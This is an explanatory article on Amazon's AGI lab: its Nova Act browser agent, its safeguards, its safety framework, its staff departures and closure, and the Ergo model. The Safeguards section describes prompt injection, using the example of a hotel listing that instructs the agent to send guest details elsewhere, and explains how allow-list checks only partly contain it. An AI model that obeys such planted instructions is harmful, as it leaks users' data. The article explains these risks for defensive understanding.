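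All these accounts come from Amazon or from customers it chose to quote, and none includes a failure rate. Hertz and Leo used Nova Act to test software, and a failed run there usually does much less harm than a mistake in a real customer's booking.

### Browser agents in late 2026

Browser agents have improved quickly since Nova Act went on sale. The top score on WebVoyager, a test of tasks on live websites, has reached 98.5%, according to Steel, a company that makes browser tools for agents. On WebArena, which has 812 tasks on self-hosted sites, the top score in Steel's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* is 74.3%, compared with about 78% for people. According to the aggregator gentic.news, general models from OpenAI and Anthropic score around 79% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop and browser tasks, and people score about 72%.

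Researchers have therefore moved on to longer tasks. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Nova Act does not appear to have outside results on any of these tests, so it is unclear how far it has kept up. The general models' scores make it harder to argue that a company needs a specialised model to operate a browser well.

### Safeguards

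By default, Nova Act's browser sessions end after 30 minutes. The agent cannot upload files or open files on the user's computer unless the developer allows it.

Browser agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in a web page for the model to read. For example, a hotel listing might contain an instruction to send the guest's details to another site. Amazon trained Nova Act to resist such attacks, but AWS warns in the service card that it cannot guarantee the agent will resist all of them.

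AWS recommends limiting the agent to approved websites, either in the program's code or in the plain-language instruction. The code is safer, because hostile text might cause the model to ignore an instruction but cannot change the program. In AWS's documented version, the program checks the web address after each look at the page and stops the run if the site is not allowed. The page has already loaded by then, so the check limits what the agent can do there but does not prevent the visit.

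Amazon gave mixed advice on how closely people should watch the agent. Its March 2025 announcement told developers that once a workflow was running properly, there was "no need to watch it perform each action". Amazon's *Nova Act* instructed users to monitor the agent and use it only on websites they trusted. The service card recommends human checks for payments and other sensitive operations, which is sensible given a reliability figure of about 90%.

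AWS reported that Nova Act blocked 96.4% of harmful user requests in an internal test, including requests for help with fraud or weapons. The card gives no equivalent figure for prompt injection. Amazon also hired outside firms to attack the system and find weaknesses, a practice called red teaming, but the card does not name the firms or report what they found.

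## The lab's place in Amazon and its closure

The lab trained Nova Act but relied on other parts of Amazon for the underlying model, computing power and customers. Executives outside the lab therefore had a large say in its future, and most of them changed jobs or left during the lab's short existence.

### From Prasad to DeSantis

Luan was Amazon's vice president of Autonomy, and his team belonged to the AGI organisation under Rohit Prasad, formerly head scientist for the Alexa voice assistant. Goldman (2025), in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad*, describes the organisation as part of a scramble to build a competitive language model after ChatGPT appeared. Former Alexa executives ran almost all of the organisation at first, so the Adept team joined as outsiders.

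On 17 December 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that Prasad would leave at the end of the year. In the memo, which Amazon published, Jassy also moved the AGI organisation into a new group with Amazon's chip design and quantum computing teams. Peter DeSantis, who had been at Amazon for more than 27 years and had run AWS's data centres and computing services, took charge of the group and reported to Jassy. Jassy expected Amazon to benefit from developing models, chips and cloud software together.

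Jassy also put Pieter Abbeel, who had announced the lab with Luan a year earlier, in charge of frontier model research, "the team that builds the base model". The memo did not mention Luan or the lab. Jassy had singled out the base model for attention, but the lab worked on agents that relied on base models built by others.

Luan left two months later, and Amazon does not appear to have named a successor. Bryan Silverthorn, a director of applied science also from Adept, continued to lead research on training agent models, according to GeekWire. It is unclear who ran the lab as a whole between February and July.

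### Nova, AWS and Anthropic

The lab built Nova Act on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, so it did not have to pay to train a large base model, which Adept had struggled to afford. This also made Nova Act's progress depend partly on another team.

AWS also gave the lab a way to reach large numbers of business customers, which Adept had lacked. In the farewell post quoted by CRN, Luan wrote that it had been "incredible to speedrun launching our own tier-1 AWS service". But AWS also sold models from other companies, including Anthropic, whose Claude models can operate a computer too. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2025, and Anthropic had agreed to train models on Amazon's Trainium chips, so Amazon made money even when a customer chose Claude over Nova Act. The Alexa+ assistant used Claude to answer some questions and the lab's technology to handle some tasks on websites.

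Amazon still had reasons to want its own agent. It would not have to share revenue with a supplier, and it would have an alternative if Anthropic raised its prices. But an agent only about as good as Claude was hard to justify once computing power ran short.

### The safety framework

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, a month before it previewed Nova Act. Frontier models are the most capable general models of their time. In the framework, Amazon promises not to release a frontier model that reaches any of three "critical capability thresholds" until it has added adequate safeguards. A model reaches a threshold if it could:

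- guide a non-expert to reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- help a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new software vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation;
- replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks such as these.

Amazon promises to test its models during training, before release and before major updates. Testers measure a model's maximum capability in each area, then check whether the safeguards are adequate. If a model exceeds a threshold, they report it to the senior vice president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers, and senior leaders decide whether to release it. Amazon also promises to publish information about its safety evaluations when it launches a frontier model. The framework gives no outside body the power to stop a release.

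Most of the risks of a browser agent fall well below these thresholds. An agent that deletes customer records or obeys an instruction hidden in a web page can do real damage even if it couldn't help anyone build a weapon. For those risks, customers had to rely on the product's safeguards and AWS's guidance.

Amazon does not appear to have published an evaluation of Nova Act under the framework. Its 2025 report, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, covered a different model. The closest is *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, a January 2026 report by Amazon's responsible AI team. In it, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues tested the general model behind Nova Act and called the results "indicative" of the custom version as well.

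They concluded that Nova 2 Lite was below all three thresholds. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, ran a study with nearly 800 participants and found that the model gave meaningful help with the technical side of planning a radiological attack, though the overall risk stayed below the threshold. Amazon responded with extra filters and monitoring. In hacking exercises, the model often identified a weakness correctly but failed to turn it into a working attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed that the model could not automate AI research to the extent described in the framework, but METR relied mainly on results supplied by Amazon.

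These results are probably a good guide to Nova Act's knowledge of weapons, since training on websites adds little about chemistry or physics. They are a weaker guide to its hacking ability, because the lab had trained Nova Act to work through websites over many steps, while Krishna and colleagues tested Nova 2 Lite with a different set of tools. The framework requires a new evaluation before any major update that could meaningfully improve a model's abilities. Amazon does not appear to have said whether it counted the lab's extra training as such an update.

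The framework also lists the lab among Amazon's "investments in advanced AI safety R&D", but the lab does not appear to have published any safety research papers. In late May 2026, the top post in *Amazon AGI Lab*, Amazon Science's feed about the lab, announced an open-source agent harness, software that connects a model to its tools. Some of the lab's training work was relevant to safety, such as penalising agents for dangerous actions, but its staff presented this mainly as a way to make agents reliable.

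### The departures

Four of the five Adept co-founders Amazon hired had left by the end of February 2026, according to GeekWire, which traced them through their LinkedIn profiles. Erich Elsen had left after four months and was a principal research scientist at Databricks, a data and AI company. Augustus Odena and Maxwell Nye had each left after about a year and were research scientists at Meta, which had turned down a deal with Adept in 2024. Only Kelsey Szot was still at Amazon.

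Luan announced on LinkedIn that he was leaving "to cook up something new". He wrote that he could have taken on more areas at Amazon, but that "with AGI so close" he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new capabilities. He had "a bet for what's next" but did not describe it, and there appear to be no public reports of what he has done since.

The timing suggests that Luan may also have left because Amazon had just reorganised its AI work around a base model he did not control. But there is no public evidence of a dispute, and Luan wrote that his team would be "in great hands" with DeSantis.

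By July more than a dozen of the people hired from Adept had left. This is a weakness of the reverse acqui-hire, since the buyer can't stop the staff from leaving, even though it keeps the licence. Luan claimed in his farewell post that Adept's technology and people "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab". If he was even partly right, Amazon's competitors also gained from know-how that Amazon had paid for.

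### The July 2026 closure

Amazon cut 16,000 jobs across the company in January 2026, then made a series of smaller cuts. On 22 July it cut jobs in the AGI organisation, according to Bensinger's *Amazon cuts jobs in its artificial general intelligence group*, a Reuters report. A spokesman said Amazon was "sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers", which meant eliminating some roles. Employees in the data services and information teams wrote online that they had lost their jobs or been otherwise affected. eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing* (2026) also lists among those affected the teams for model customisation and post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful one.

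Later that week The Information reported that Amazon was closing the lab. A spokesperson confirmed to GeekWire that the San Francisco site would close as part of the same layoffs, but that Abbeel's research would continue. Amazon let the affected employees look for other roles in the company and offered those in the US 90 days of pay and benefits.

Amazon did not disclose how many people at the lab lost their jobs. The Information put the team at about 80 people at its peak, but some had left by July and others may have found new roles at Amazon. The Next Web's later article *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* describes the closed site as "an 80-person research group", which seems to treat the peak as the final headcount. CRN had reported that some of the lab's staff worked in Boston. It is unclear what happened to them, because the spokesperson confirmed only the San Francisco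 closure.

Amazon gave no specific reason for closing the lab. Saving on salaries is unlikely to have been the main reason, since the company expected to spend about $200 billion on data centres and other capital investment in 2026. The changes Amazon made to its models that summer suggest that it wanted to concentrate its researchers and computing power on fewer projects.

### The end of most Nova models

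On 28 July Business Insider reported that Amazon had begun winding down most of its main Nova models. *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul*, a Reuters summary of the report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, lists the high-end models Premier and Omni, the video generator Reel and the image generator Canvas. Employees said these products were in "keep the lights on" mode, meaning Amazon would maintain them for existing customers but do little to improve them.

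Three of the four also had official end dates. AWS planned to retire Premier on 14 September 2026 and Canvas and Reel on 30 September, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026). Omni, which Amazon had introduced only the previous December, had no end date, so its lower priority did not necessarily mean Amazon would retire it.

Amazon moved the resources to Frontier Model Research, the team under Abbeel, which became a top priority in 2026. Under Prasad, the company had developed separate models for text, images and video. DeSantis wanted its researchers and scarce computing power to go into fewer, more ambitious models. His reasoning was similar to the argument Luan and Abbeel had made when they founded the lab, that a small team would have more computing power for each researcher.

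Amazon kept Nova Act and Nova 2 Lite, the model it was built on, along with the speech model Nova 2 Sonic and Nova Forge, a service for building custom models. Customers could still buy Nova Act after Amazon closed the site where much of its research team had worked. Accounts differ on how much work Amazon still planned to do on the agent. eWeek reported that development was continuing, whereas Li Jia (2026), summarising the Business Insider report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, wrote only that Amazon would keep maintaining and supporting it. Li also reported that employees were unsure about the future of the whole Nova line.

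### Retreat or concentration

The Next Web saw the closure as Amazon's exit from the race to build the most capable models, writing that the company "has stopped trying to build the cleverest brain itself". eWeek instead thought Amazon was becoming more selective, and The Decoder argued in *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* that Amazon was not leaving the race, because the resources were going to Abbeel's team.

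The best argument for a retreat is that Amazon can profit from AI without a leading model of its own. By July 2026 OpenAI had committed to spend $138 billion on AWS computing and Anthropic more than $100 billion, according to The Next Web. Amazon was also one of the largest investors in both companies. In June DeSantis admitted that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the largest and most demanding work. But he said Amazon aimed to build one of the most capable models available, and a spokesperson denied that the company was retreating.

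On 1 December 2026, at its annual re:Invent conference, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The model came from Abbeel's team. Frontier Model Research wrote the announcement, *Introducing Amazon Ergo*, and published the weights under its own name. Ergo is almost certainly the upcoming model that Business Insider had reported on, though Amazon did not use the Nova name.

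Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion at a time, which makes it cheaper to run (Gillin, 2026, *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*). Ergo also shows what DeSantis's group could gain by designing models and chips together. It produces more than 400 tokens (short pieces of text) a second on Amazon's Trainium3 chips, and 2,200 when Amazon adds a second, purpose-built processor.

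Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with open-weight rivals, including the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These are five of its twelve benchmarks, with scores out of 100:

| Benchmark | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's own software tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
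| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 58.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.4 | 69.5 | 68.5 |

Among open-weight models, Ergo scored best on four of the twelve benchmarks and Kimi on the other eight. Three of Ergo's four wins were on Amazon's internal tests. Amazon kept the data for those tests out of training, but the tests draw on its own business, so they may still favor Ergo.

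Gillin reported that DeSantis told the conference Ergo came close to the newest closed models but did not quite match them. That is fair for DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA, where Ergo beat both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but too generous for the longest tasks, where Fable 5.2 scored more than three times as high as Ergo. DeSantis also said that Ergo was ahead of the best models from a few months earlier. This claim is better supported, since Ergo beat both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on eleven of the twelve benchmarks.

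Ergo's case is stronger on price and speed. On AI SWE it cost $1.41 per task, about 10% less than Kimi, and took about two thirds as long.

The release is strong evidence that Amazon had not given up building large models. It had concentrated on one, which is competitive among open-weight models but behind the best closed ones. LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) describes Ergo as Amazon's return to the race, with the more modest aim of having models good enough for its own and its customers' needs.

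Amazon built Ergo for agents that write software and do office work. None of the twelve benchmarks tests whether a model can operate a web browser, which was the lab's own field, so the scores don't show whether Ergo could do what Nova Act does.
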